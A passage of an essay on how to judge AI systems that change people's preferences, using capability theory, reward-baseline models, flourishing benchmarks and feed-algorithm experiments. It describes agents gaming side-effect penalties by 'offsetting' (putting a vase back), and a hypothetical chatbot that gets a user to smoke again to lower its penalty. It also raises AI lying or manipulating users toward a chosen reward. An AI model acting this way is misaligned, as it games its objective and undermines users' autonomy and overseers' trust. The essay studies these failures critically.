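The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point about poverty. People who live for years with hunger or subordination often learn to enjoy small mercies and stop hoping for more, so their stated desires make their deprivation look milder than it is. Sen cited a 1944 survey, taken the year after the Bengal famine, in which widows complained of poor health far less often than widowers, although widows were among the more deprived groups in Indian society.

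In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described how such preferences changed among women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this, because they knew no other way of living. After a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation, they began to demand clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker. Nussbaum counts this as progress, although the women became less satisfied with what they had. Comparison with a natural-shift baseline would show that the programme strongly influenced their preferences, but it couldn't show that the influence was good.

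### The argument from adaptive preferences

Defenders of an objective-good standard can put their case in five steps:

1. Conditions such as poverty, a marriage law or an AI system can shape the wants of the people who live with them.
2. If we judge such conditions by whether people's wants are satisfied, bad conditions can pass because they have taught people to want less.
3. We should therefore judge conditions by something that doesn't depend on the wants they may have shaped.
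4. Whether a woman is well nourished, can read or has anyone to turn to doesn't depend on whether she wants these things.
5. So we should judge conditions, and the preference changes they cause, by their effect on goods like these.

The first three steps count against user satisfaction as a test of AI, but not against the natural-shift baseline, because that baseline also excludes wants the AI has shaped. To reject the baseline, a defender of objective goods has to apply the first step to preferences formed without AI as well. The women in Andhra Pradesh had low expectations that no AI had caused, and a baseline drawn from their unassisted preferences would have included those expectations in the assessment.

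Someone could also accept the third step and turn to idealised wants, the wants people would have if they were well informed and had thought carefully. Defenders of objective goods can reply that nobody can observe idealised wants, and that to work them out we would first have to decide what counts as good information and careful thought. Nutrition and literacy are easier to check. But this practical advantage doesn't prove that nutrition is good for someone who would reject it after full reflection.

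In the fourth step, an objective standard is well protected against a change in one user's wants, but less so against a change that affects a whole society. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, point out that technology can change how people understand a good as well as how much of it they have. Social media, for instance, has shaped how people think about personal relationships. If enough people come to regard chatbots as friends, the people who apply the standard may eventually do so too.

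### Which goods, and for whom?

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well for the person living it. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) sorts the main answers into four families. Hedonic theories define well-being as happiness, and conative theories as getting what one wants, sometimes counting only informed wants. Perfectionist theories concern virtue and the excellent use of human capacities. On objective-list theories, certain things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Typical lists include close relationships, autonomy, accomplishment and an understanding of oneself and the world.

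An objective-list theory can include happiness on its list, as long as happiness isn't the whole of well-being. Its holders can therefore agree that the Alice who eats badly without guilt has gained some peace of mind and still say that she has lost something important by losing her health.

The capability approach, which Sen began and Nussbaum developed, distinguishes what people do from what they could do. A functioning is something a person achieves, such as being nourished or taking part in a strike. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve it. Ratti and Graves use the standard example of a person who fasts and a person who starves. Both go without food, so their functioning is the same, but only the person who fasts could eat.

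Not every opportunity matters. Ratti and Graves observe that the capability to become a hitman adds nothing to human flourishing. Nussbaum's answer is a list of ten central capabilities that she considers necessary for a life worthy of human dignity:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason
- affiliation
- relations with other species
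- play
- control over one's environment

Nussbaum addressed this list to governments, which she thinks should secure at least a threshold level of every item for every citizen. A surplus of one item can't make up for a shortage of another. Applying the list to a chatbot or a recommender is a later extension.

Several capabilities on Nussbaum's list bear directly on AI influence. Practical reason is the ability to form one's own idea of a good life and reflect critically on it. An AI damages it when a user can no longer question the goals the AI has encouraged. Affiliation covers living with other people, caring about them and having their respect. A companion chatbot can support this or replace it. "Senses, imagination and thought" includes the ability to think and create in a way that education has developed, so it matters for AI tutors and for chatbots that write students' essays. Nussbaum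 gives practical reason and affiliation a special role because they shape how people exercise all the other capabilities.

Sen declined to fix a list of capabilities. He thought that the right ones depend on the purpose of the assessment and that people should select them through public discussion. He defined functionings as the things a person may value doing or being, which leaves more room for differences between societies.

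That flexibility matters when an AI can change what people value. If assessors counted only the capabilities a user currently values, a chatbot could get a better assessment by making her care less about the capabilities it damages. Nussbaum's list doesn't change when a user's values do, though how she arrived at it and whether other cultures should accept it are disputed. Sen's approach offers some protection too, because one user's changed values don't settle a public discussion. But Laukkonen and colleagues report that over a billion people use standalone AI systems each month, and systems with that reach could influence the discussion.

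### Turning the view into a test

To apply the position to a particular AI system, an assessor could proceed as follows:

1. List the goods and capabilities the system is likely to affect. For a tutor, these would include knowledge, the ability to study alone and practical reason.
2. Record what users do and what they could do before they start using the system, then record both again after their preferences have changed.
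3. Check whether any important capability has fallen below an acceptable level, even if others have improved.
4. Find out whether users can still revise the new preference.

The last step is to distinguish teaching from capture. If a tutor gets a pupil to love chess, the pupil's practical reason is intact as long as she understands what she is giving up for it and could lose interest without much difficulty. The case is different if the tutor has taught her to panic whenever she misses a day. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) similarly distinguishes satisfying a want that a system has induced from supporting a commitment that someone has reflected on and can revise. On Ruan's account, people need meaningful options, an understanding of the consequences and the ability to refuse or leave. Ruan warns that an AI acting for someone could pursue their stated goal while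 gradually making them less able to change it.

Comparing a person's capabilities before and after they start using an AI can mislead, because other events also change those capabilities. People lose touch with friends when they move or have children, for example, and a chatbot they start using at the same time didn't cause that. To find out what the AI did, an assessor has to estimate what the person's capabilities would have been without it. Ruan defines value accordingly, as the difference an intervention makes relative to a credible baseline. The objective-good position therefore uses counterfactuals to find out what the AI caused, while the natural-shift position also uses them to decide which preferences to judge the result by.

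### A companion chatbot

Nora moves to a new city and starts talking to a companion chatbot in the evenings. At first she also sees a few friends each week and wishes she saw them more. A year later she prefers the chatbot, turns down most invitations and says she is content. By her current preferences, the chatbot has served her well.

Her report is compatible with two quite different situations.

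| | Nora's options are still open | Nora's options have gone |
|---|---|---|
| Evenings | She talks to the chatbot | She talks to the chatbot |
| What she reports | She is content | She is content |
| Friends | They would welcome her back | They stopped calling months ago |
| Social skills | She can still handle a disagreement | She avoids anyone who might disagree with her |
| Doubts about the chatbot | She thinks them over and could try a month without it | The chatbot soothes them away, and a night without it distresses her |

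In the second situation, Nora has lost much of her capability for affiliation and some of her practical reason. Her contentment doesn't undo the loss, just as the fox still can't reach the grapes after it stops wanting them.

Defenders of objective goods can disagree about the first situation. If friendship itself is on the list of goods, Nora has lost something good by seeing so little of her friends. On the capability approach, she is like the person who fasts, because she could have company and chooses not to. The approach's defenders cite this respect for choice as part of their reply to the charge of paternalism.

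But the capability for friendship is hard to separate from the wish for it. Friendship involves caring about someone, so if Nora stops caring about her friends, it is doubtful that she could still have those friendships whenever she chose. Her friends may also drift away if she doesn't answer their messages. The first situation can therefore turn into the second without any further change in the chatbot, and an assessor would have to check on Nora more than once.

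Existing evidence covers only part of this. In Shi and colleagues' month-long trial, the share of participants who would choose to confide in a human fell, but the survey didn't show whether they had become less able to do so. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* is more relevant, because someone who finds human company more of an effort has lost some of her ease in affiliation, even if she still has all her friends.

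The chatbot could also do Nora good, by helping her sleep or letting her rehearse a difficult conversation before she has it with her sister. Suppose that without any chatbot she would have become lonely, given up on her friends and stopped wanting company. A chatbot that left this course unchanged would match her natural shift. A chatbot that encouraged her to join a choir would depart from that shift, but it would be the better product on the objective-good position.

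### The privileged reward

In Carroll and colleagues' model of changing preferences, the closest counterpart to an objective-good standard is the privileged reward. Designers choose one reward function, $R_{\theta^*}$, and have the AI maximise the expected sum of that reward over all steps, whatever the person comes to want. Scoring by initial preferences works the same way, except that $\theta^*$ must be the preferences the person started with.

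In one case, Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he first uses the system. If designers give priority to natural Bob's scores, the AI stops at once, whereas under the natural-shifts objective it would have shown him one more video first.

Diana is tired, and an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. Her case has the same numbers as Bob's, but designers can prioritise the scores she gives once she is energised, and the AI then nudges her every time. Designers can therefore protect Bob and encourage Diana by choosing a different reward function for each. A rule that uses only the numbers cannot do this.

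That difference comes entirely from the designers' choice. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with the objective if the chosen reward function leads to good behaviour, but they stress that choosing one means taking a moral position. A privileged reward doesn't have to come from an objective list. One of their examples is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligent AI should act on an idealised want, namely what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Another is correcting for cognitive biases in a person's preferences.

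A reward function produces a single number, so designers who use a list of goods still need exchange rates between health, knowledge and friendship. Nussbaum's thresholds rule out some of those exchanges. Designers could instead require every capability to stay above a threshold and maximise the reward only among policies that meet this condition. But someone would have to set the thresholds, and Ratti and Graves note that Nussbaum doesn't make clear where hers lie.

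Capabilities are also hard to represent in the model. The reward function scores an action and the states of the world before and after it, whereas a capability concerns what a person could do. Designers would have to include the options open to Nora in their description of the world, as well as how she spends her evenings. Her ability to revise her preference is even harder to include, because it concerns possible changes from one cognitive state to another, which the reward function doesn't score. Carroll and colleagues suggest that extending the model to score these changes might help capture personal autonomy and the legitimacy of influence.

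A privileged reward also does not guarantee that the person will come to share the preferences behind it. If designers privilege Derek's early ambition to be a poet, the AI makes him a poet who hates his life. A list that included accomplishment but left out happiness could have the same result. The objective does not limit the AI's methods either. An AI rewarded only for Alice's health might lie to her to get her to eat well. Carroll and colleagues warn that a badly chosen objective can reward deceit, manipulation or coercion. Putting practical reason on the list gives designers grounds to penalise lying, provided they can measure the damage it does.

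### Audits, floors and user choice

Ratti and Graves propose that companies audit AI tools for their effects on central capabilities. They focus on conversion factors, the personal, social and environmental conditions that let someone turn a resource into a real opportunity. A bicycle greatly expands what people can do in the Netherlands, which has cycle lanes, but not in a desert. Auditors would investigate which conversion factors users need in order to benefit from a tool, and how its designers have accounted for them.

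To illustrate the problem, Ratti and Graves describe a widely used algorithm for predicting health risks. It rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients because it used spending on healthcare as a stand-in for need. Spending is a reasonable guide to need only for people who already have access to care.

Their audit has four steps:

1. Developers write a detailed account of how they built the tool, including their data and assumptions.
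2. Software flags the passages that concern conversion factors.
3. Internal auditors, who are ethicists or social scientists, analyse those passages.
4. The auditors and developers meet to discuss changes to the design.

The same reasoning applies to companion chatbots. Rehearsing a conversation helps a user who has someone to talk to afterwards. A chatbot that replaces some human contact might still add to what someone housebound by illness can do, while the same product reduces what Nora can do. A company that treats hours of use as a sign of benefit would miss this difference, much as the health algorithm missed patients who couldn't get care. Ratti and Graves designed the audit for medical tools and illustrate it with an imagined meal-delivery programme for people with diabetes, so the audit remains a proposal. Their questions also concern who can benefit from a tool. To cover preference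 change, an auditor would also have to ask whether users can still revise what they have come to want.

Ruan's broader proposal defines economic value as a contribution to people's and communities' lasting capability to flourish, within social and planetary limits. Ruan lists physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, and leaves the list open to additions. Assessors may weigh gains against losses only above agreed minimum levels. For example, a large gain in convenient entertainment shouldn't automatically make up for the loss of a community's basic health or autonomy. On this view, many users' enjoyment of a companion app couldn't offset the isolation of others. Ruan deliberately offers no equations and leaves measurement to later work.

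Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers from universities, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want developers to train AI systems to support flourishing as well as to avoid harm. They argue that training on preferences falls short because people may prefer flattery to truth, or quick answers to real understanding. They want all four families of theory to inform AI design, rather than an objective list alone, and they want users and communities to decide what flourishing means for them. For instance, a user might authorise a system to hold her to her long-term goals. In their view, this consent separates guidance from paternalism.

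That choice weakens the protection against adaptive preferences. If Nora sets her goals before she meets the chatbot, it can remind her that she wanted to keep her friends. A year later, she may set different goals and ask for a chatbot that never mentions them. Laukkonen and colleagues say that a system should track how its users' needs, values and vulnerabilities change, but tracking the change in Nora would not by itself give a reason to favour one version of her goals over the other.

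### Scoring language models on flourishing

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, a project directed by the technology company Gloo. The benchmark tests language models against seven goods: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Six come from the work of Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. Hilliard and colleagues added faith as the seventh, citing research by the Barna Group, although VanderWeele had treated religious community as a route to flourishing rather than a component of it.

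The benchmark has 1,229 questions. More than three quarters have fixed correct answers, and many of these come from existing exams in subjects such as medicine, philosophy and personal finance. The rest ask for advice in realistic situations. Other language models, each instructed to act as an expert in one dimension, score the advice with a rubric of 25 yes-or-no questions. Each judge also scores answers from other dimensions that it rates as relevant to its own. For example, if a model giving advice on retirement savings suggests talking to family, the relationships judge scores that part.

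Each dimension $d$ has three scores out of 100: $O_d$ for questions with fixed answers, $S_d$ for advice within the dimension, and $T_d$ for relevant advice given in other dimensions. The dimension's score is their geometric mean,

$$F_d = (O_d \, S_d \, T_d)^{1/3},$$

and the overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores. On faith, for example, OpenAI's o3 scored 74, 43 and 25, which gives 43.

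Hilliard and colleagues tested 28 models, of which o3 scored highest at 72, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 68 and Grok 3 at 67. None reached 90, the threshold they set for strong alignment and describe as "somewhat arbitrary".

| Dimension | Average of 28 models | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Finances | 81 | 88 |
| Health | 72 | 83 |
| Relationships | 67 | 79 |
| Happiness | 65 | 68 |
| Character | 58 | 87 |
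| Meaning | 56 | 66 |
| Faith | 35 | 43 |

Hilliard and colleagues chose the geometric mean so that strength in one dimension couldn't hide weakness in another. The effect is modest unless a score is very low. An ordinary average would have given o3 about 73 instead of 72. If its faith score had been 10, the geometric mean would have fallen to 58 and the ordinary average to 69. Only a zero in one of the dimensions forces the overall score to zero, so high scores can still make up for a low one in ways that Nussbaum's thresholds would rule out. The choice of dimensions affects o3's score more than the choice of average, since o3 would have scored 78 without faith.

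Newer models score higher. The leaders among the 36 models in Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) scored 83 or 84. But the two sets of results don't make a reliable trend. The average for faith rose from 35 in the 2025 paper to 80 in the 2026 report, a jump too large to attribute to better models without evidence that the scoring stayed the same. Individual results can also be unstable. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the fixed-answer character questions fell from 83% to 37% between December 2025 and June 2026, though Gloo kept the same test configuration. Scores also depend on the standard the judges use. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) applies the same seven dimensions from a Christian viewpoint, and by that measure the average faith score in Gloo's June results was 50.

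The main difficulty with using the benchmark to judge preference change is that it scores what models write and doesn't follow the people who read it. A chatbot could give Nora excellent advice about friendship in reply to a single question and still take up all her evenings. Laukkonen and colleagues make the same criticism of current flourishing tests, most of which use single questions and answers. They call for studies that follow users over time to see whether an AI helps them grow or makes them dependent on it. Such studies are slow, so Laukkonen and colleagues also suggest early signs to look for, such as whether someone can later do alone a task that the AI first helped them with.

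Researchers who follow users will still have to choose their questions carefully. Hilliard and colleagues use VanderWeele's definition of close relationships, which includes being "content with friendships and relationships" and having relationships as satisfying as one would want. Nora would score well on both. Researchers who relied on those answers alone would again be judging the chatbot by wants it had helped to form. They would also have to find out whether anyone still calls her and whether she could manage a month without the chatbot.

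## Which world without the AI, and can it be measured?

Both positions rely on a comparison with a world without the AI, so anyone applying them has to decide what would have taken the AI's place.

For a social media feed, at least five answers are plausible:

- No platform. The user spends the time on something else, which could mean seeing friends or opening a rival app with its own algorithm.
- Random content. The platform shows posts without selecting them, like the random recommender that Carroll and colleagues simulated. The posts still come from people who may have written them to please an algorithm.
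- A chronological feed. The user sees the newest posts from the accounts she follows, some of which the algorithm may have suggested to her.
- The previous algorithm. This is the natural comparison for a company deciding whether to release an update.
- A person doing the same job. An editor could choose the news, for example, just as a human tutor is the comparison for an AI tutor in *Constructive Alignment*.

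### One change, three verdicts

Tomas gets his news from a video app. When he joined, researchers asked him how much he wanted to see angry political videos, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (nothing else). He answered 40, and added that he didn't want the number to rise. A year later he answers 50.

Suppose we also knew exactly what he would have answered in each of the five other worlds, and we ignored differences of three points or less.

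| World without the algorithm | Tomas's answer there | Difference the algorithm makes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 42 | +8 | Harmful |
| Random content | 46 | +4 | Harmful |
| Chronological feed | 49 | +1 | Negligible |
| Previous algorithm | 60 | −10 | Beneficial |
| Human editor | 44 | +6 | Harmful |

Without the app, Tomas would have watched local television, which shows few angry videos. A random feed would have shown him more, because the app is full of them. He follows several angry commentators, so a chronological feed would have changed him almost as much as the current algorithm did. The previous algorithm promoted those commentators even more than the current one does.

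We can use the baseline only to measure how far the algorithm has moved Tomas and in which direction. We judge whether that change is harmful or beneficial by the wish he expressed when he joined. But even if that wish is settled and every number is exact, the verdict depends on which world without the algorithm we choose for the comparison.

The right comparison depends on the decision. If Tomas is deciding whether to install the app, he should compare it with having no app. An engineer who wants to know whether ranking does any damage should compare it with a chronological feed, and a manager deciding on an update should compare it with the previous algorithm. Because these baselines differ, the company could truthfully report an improvement while a regulator truthfully reports harm.

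A company that compared each algorithm only with the previous one could also miss the cumulative change. If each of ten updates raised Tomas's answer by two points, the company would judge each update negligible, but together they would raise his answer by twenty points.

### Baselines in research on side effects

Researchers met a simpler form of this problem when they tried to stop AI agents from causing unnecessary damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave an agent a reward for its task and subtracted a penalty for its effects on everything else:

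$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the state of the world after the agent acts, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state. The function $d$ measures the difference between the two states, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference counts. The DeepMind researchers compared three baselines in small grid worlds.

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. It fails when the world changes for reasons other than the agent's actions. In one test, a sushi dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it arrives. The agent can reach its goal without touching the dish. But the starting state contained uneaten sushi, so under two of the three measures of difference from the baseline tested, the agent took the dish off the belt to stop the customer eating it. An AI that used people's starting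 preferences as its baseline would similarly treat the normal changes in a teenager's preferences as damage to prevent.

A second option is to compare the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 definition of influence uses this kind of baseline. With this baseline, the agent no longer interferes with the sushi, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. In another test, the agent is rewarded for lifting a vase off the belt before it reaches the end and breaks. Under five of the eight versions of the penalty, the agent lifted the vase off, collected its reward and then put the vase back. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent was penalized for as long as the vase stayed whole. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior offsetting.

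Offsetting could be much worse with people. Suppose a chatbot gets a reward when Maya goes a month without smoking. At every later step, it is penalized for the difference between her preferences and those she would have had without it. Without the chatbot, she would still have wanted to smoke. Once it has the reward, it can reduce the penalty by getting her to start again.

This baseline also gets harder to estimate with time. A week after Maya starts using the chatbot, we can guess fairly well what she would have wanted without it. But if she had never used it and had kept smoking, five years later she might have a different job, different friends and a diagnosis that made her quit.

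Krakovna and colleagues favour a third baseline, which they call stepwise inaction. It compares the present state with the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Farquhar and colleagues use a similar baseline. In the tests, agents with a stepwise baseline left the sushi alone and kept the vase safe, because they were penalised for each change only once, when they made it.

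The simplest stepwise comparison misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the conveyor belt, the vase is still whole at the next step. By the time it breaks, doing nothing would also lead to a broken vase, so the agent is never penalized. Krakovna and colleagues fix this by simulating forward from both the world where the agent acted and the world where it didn't, with the agent doing nothing further in either, and comparing what happens later. The comparison needs the same fix when a feed gets someone to follow an angry commentator whose posts take months to change her views.

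The fix still gives the agent no reason to repair old damage, because once it has been penalized for an action, the consequences become part of its new starting point. Doing nothing can also be a harmful default. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an AI driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. The crash would spill the passenger's coffee anyway, so the AI isn't penalized for spilling it. Similarly, if a companion chatbot suddenly stopped replying to someone who had talked to it every night for a year, that person might be distraught, and almost anything else the chatbot did would look good by comparison.

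Changing what counts as a difference can remove some of these problems. In the vase test, agents that compared with inaction from the start did not offset if the penalty counted only options lost for good. The agent could always put the vase back on the belt, so lifting it off incurred no penalty and gave the agent nothing to undo. For Maya, such a penalty would count only changes that she couldn't reverse. It would let the chatbot help her quit, but it would also ignore a reversible change that lasted for decades.

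These results come from small grid worlds where the researchers gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing, and nobody has such a model of a person.

### Why the comparison is hard to measure

Preferences inferred from behaviour are only as accurate as the assumed rule for how people choose. Suppose Inés watches three videos about plane crashes before every flight. Her viewing record would be the same whether she enjoys them or is frightened and unable to stop.

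In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a model with a worse choice rule also predicted choices less accurately. A real platform could therefore check prediction accuracy for a warning sign that its choice rule is wrong. But accurate predictions wouldn't settle the case of Inés, because both explanations predict the same clicks. The researchers also acknowledge that what they call preferences are a stand-in for behaviour at one moment and don't capture what people want in the long term.

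Models of users also have to predict how people would respond to recommenders that nobody has tried. The training data comes from older recommenders, and a new one would produce histories that aren't in it. Carroll and colleagues hope that a platform has used enough different recommenders in the past to make the data varied enough. But their method bases each prediction on earlier simulated choices, so an early mistake affects every later prediction. The data is even less help with the no-platform baseline, since it doesn't cover what people do off the platform.

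When a feed and its user's choices influence each other, small errors in the estimated rate of change grow over time. Suppose angry posts make up 20% of what Tomas sees, and each month he follows a few more angry accounts. If this raises the share by 2% of its current value each month, it reaches about 32% after two years, compared with about 41% at 3% a month. A short trial might not distinguish these rates. Researchers also can't assume that a shift will keep growing, because some fade quickly, as the change in value priorities did in *Deflecting the Value Compass*.

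#### Users affect one another

A treatment can affect untreated people through their friends. *Social influence and political mobilization* describes an experiment that randomised messages encouraging 61 million Facebook users to vote in the 2010 US congressional elections. About 60,000 recipients voted because of the messages, as did another 280,000 of their friends, mainly close friends who probably knew them offline.

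Comparing people who got the message with people who didn't would measure only the direct effect. Because the researchers assigned messages at random, both groups would have about the same number of friends who received one, so the friends' influence would cancel out. The comparison would miss more than four fifths of the extra votes here.

The people who write posts also respond to the algorithm. If Tomas alone switches to a chronological feed, he still sees posts by commentators who have learned what the algorithm promotes. If everyone switched, the commentators might write differently. An experiment that moves individuals between feeds can't measure what would happen in that case.

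#### Few people remain unexposed

The people who avoid an AI system aren't a random sample of the population. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, studied active US users of X in 2023. Before the experiment, 76% of them used the default algorithmic feed. The 24% who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more likely to have a college education (63% against 56%), and more likely to use X for hard news (73% against 68%).

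Researchers can adjust for education and age more easily than for these people's reasons for changing the setting. Those reasons, such as a dislike of having a machine choose for them, could also affect how they respond when one does. The algorithm also still affected them indirectly, because they were reading posts from people who used the algorithmic feed.

Chatbots make the problem worse because they can influence people who don't use them. A pupil who has never used one may have a teacher who plans lessons with AI and friends who ask a chatbot for advice. Once this is normal, researchers may not find anyone whose preferences developed without AI, even among people without a chatbot account.

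### What the experiments found

Experiments on real platforms don't need simulated users, but each tests only some of the possible worlds. The best-known study of the chronological baseline is *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), which academics conducted with Meta during the 2020 US election. They moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, though those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. The researchers detected no effect on political attitudes or polarisation.

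Related experiments on Facebook changed part of the feed and left the rest of the algorithm in place. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a trial with 23,377 users during the same election. The researchers cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight attitude measures, including feelings about the parties and belief in false claims. According to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Guess by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, reducing reshared posts didn't change political attitudes either.

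Other researchers have tested the no-platform baseline by paying people to deactivate their Facebook accounts. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* mentions a 2018 experiment in which users stayed off Facebook for a month. Gauthier and colleagues say this reduced political polarisation. They add that deactivation during the 2020 election lowered self-reported net votes for Trump, though the effect missed the threshold that study's researchers had set in advance.

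*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports another deactivation experiment, held during the 2022 French presidential election. It pools the results with those of earlier studies and estimates that leaving Facebook raised well-being by 0.05 standard deviations, a very small effect equivalent to moving someone from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. People who left also knew less about the news. An assessor who counts both knowledge and well-being as goods would find a loss as well as a gain.

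#### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey. Some had used the chronological feed before the trial and others the algorithmic one, so the researchers could study the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off.

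Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved people's political opinions in a conservative direction. Across all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties didn't measurably change.

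The corresponding difference from turning the algorithm off was 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. A lack of participants doesn't explain this result, since about 3,800 people started on the algorithmic feed and only about 1,200 on the chronological one.

The accounts people followed may explain the asymmetry. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and people who turned it off kept following the accounts they had found. Among people who started the trial without the algorithm, the chronological feeds of those who spent the trial with it on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who never turned it on. This estimate comes from a smaller group who agreed to install a browser extension.

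So the baseline a chronological feed provides depends on whether someone has already used the algorithm. A person who has never used it sees something close to her own choices, while someone who has used it for years also sees accounts it led her to follow. If Gauthier and colleagues are right, Meta's users may have shown no change because the algorithm had already shaped whom they followed.

That explanation isn't certain. The people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they may be easier to influence. Gauthier and colleagues found the same asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and similar traits, but they say they can't rule out differences in personality. X in 2023 also differed from Facebook in 2020. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and showed fewer posts from news organisations, which made up 27% of the chronological feed and 11% of the algorithmic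 one.

Another experiment on X suggests that a feed's effect doesn't depend only on which feed users start with. Researchers used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 US users, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* reports that the users' feelings about the opposing party shifted within days. These users were not turning the algorithm on for the first time. Moving one kind of post up or down may affect attitudes even when switching the whole feed to chronological order doesn't.

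Few of these experiments measured preferences in the sense that matters here.

| Experiment | World without the usual algorithm | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feed, for people used to the algorithm | Attitudes and behaviour |
| *Like-minded sources on Facebook* | Same platform with less like-minded content | Attitudes and beliefs |
| Facebook deactivation | No Facebook | Well-being, knowledge and attitudes |
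| Re-ranking on X | Same platform with hostile posts moved up or down | Attitudes |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological feed, for people with and without earlier exposure | Attitudes, policy priorities and behaviour |

The policy priorities in the X trial come closest to measuring preferences, because people ranked the issues they wanted politicians to deal with. Their answers about the Trump investigations could have changed because they had learned or been told something new, without any change in what they wanted. None of the experiments tested random content or content chosen by a human editor.

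### Using several baselines

Defenders of the natural-shift position can accept that there are several worlds without the AI and still use the baseline. They can ask researchers to report the result for each plausible world and the range, which for Tomas is −10 to +8. If every comparison showed a change in the same direction, the choice between them would matter little. When the directions differ, comparing the results can show where an effect comes from. The app raised Tomas's answer by eight points compared with having no app, and a chronological feed would have raised it by seven, so the ranking algorithm added only one. A regulator would therefore do better to examine the content available on the app than its ranking.

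The X trial complicates this calculation. If the algorithm helped Tomas find the commentators he follows, then some of the seven points are also due to the algorithm. To find out how many, researchers would need to study people who had used the app without ever using the algorithm.

A company can create a comparison group by keeping some users on an old version or a chronological feed from the day they join. It could then compare each update with the original product as well as with the last version, so ten two-point shifts in the same direction would show up as a twenty-point shift. The group would have to last for years. The new version could still affect its members through friends who use it, and if that version were better, the company would be withholding it from them.

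A range also suits what Carroll and colleagues intended natural shifts to do in 2022, which was to trigger investigation. A company could agree to investigate any system that departs far from at least one plausible baseline. It should name those baselines before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to drop the unflattering ones. This rule would catch more harmful systems but also flag many harmless ones. With a three-point limit, it would flag Tomas's app under four of the five comparisons, including the one in which the app had improved.

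Training an AI is harder, because its objective must give every action a single score. A designer could use the lowest score an action gets under any baseline. The AI would then avoid actions that score badly under even one baseline, and the more baselines the designer added, the less the AI could do.

An objective-good standard doesn't remove the need to choose a comparison world. A companion chatbot may leave someone with fewer friends than if she had joined a choir, but more than if she had stayed at home alone. Minimum levels help because an assessor can find that she has nobody to turn to without imagining another world, but the assessor still has to choose a comparison before blaming the chatbot.

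### An experiment that would show how much the choice matters

For any baseline $b$, let $m_b$ be people's average preference in that world and $m_{AI}$ their average preference with the AI. The measured effect of the AI is

$$\Delta_b = m_{AI} - m_b.$$

If we subtract the effect measured against one baseline from the effect measured against another, the AI's own term cancels:

$$\Delta_b - \Delta_{b'} = m_{b'} - m_b.$$

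The disagreement between two baselines is therefore the difference between the two worlds without the AI. Researchers could measure it without testing the AI, by randomly assigning people to those worlds and comparing the preferences they end up with. If these were similar across all the groups, the choice of baseline would hardly matter.

For a feed, this would mean five groups: no platform, random content, a chronological feed, an older algorithm and a human editor. Participants should be new to the platform. The researchers would assign whole communities, such as schools or towns, so that most of a person's friends were in the same group. They would ask everyone the same questions over at least a year and have them choose from the same menu of content, since choices from different feeds aren't comparable.

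Halfway through, the researchers could move half of the communities using the older algorithm to the chronological feed. If these users' preferences came to match those of people who had used the chronological feed from the start, companies could measure a natural-shift baseline by switching an algorithm off. If a gap remained, as the X trial suggests it might, only people who had never used the algorithm could provide that baseline.

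To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

people. For a difference of 0.12, the size of the shift on X, this comes to about 1,090. Assigning whole communities raises the number, because people in the same town tend to resemble each other. With 100 participants in each community and 5% of the variation in preferences lying between communities, each group would need about six times as many people. Five groups would need about 32,000 people in 320 communities. To detect a difference as small as 0.05, the researchers would need nearly 190,000.

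That is large, but a company launching a new product could manage it by randomising the order in which towns or schools receive the product. It is too late to do this with the large social platforms, since almost every community already uses them. It may still be possible with AI tutors and companions in some places, if researchers recruit the comparison groups before the products arrive.

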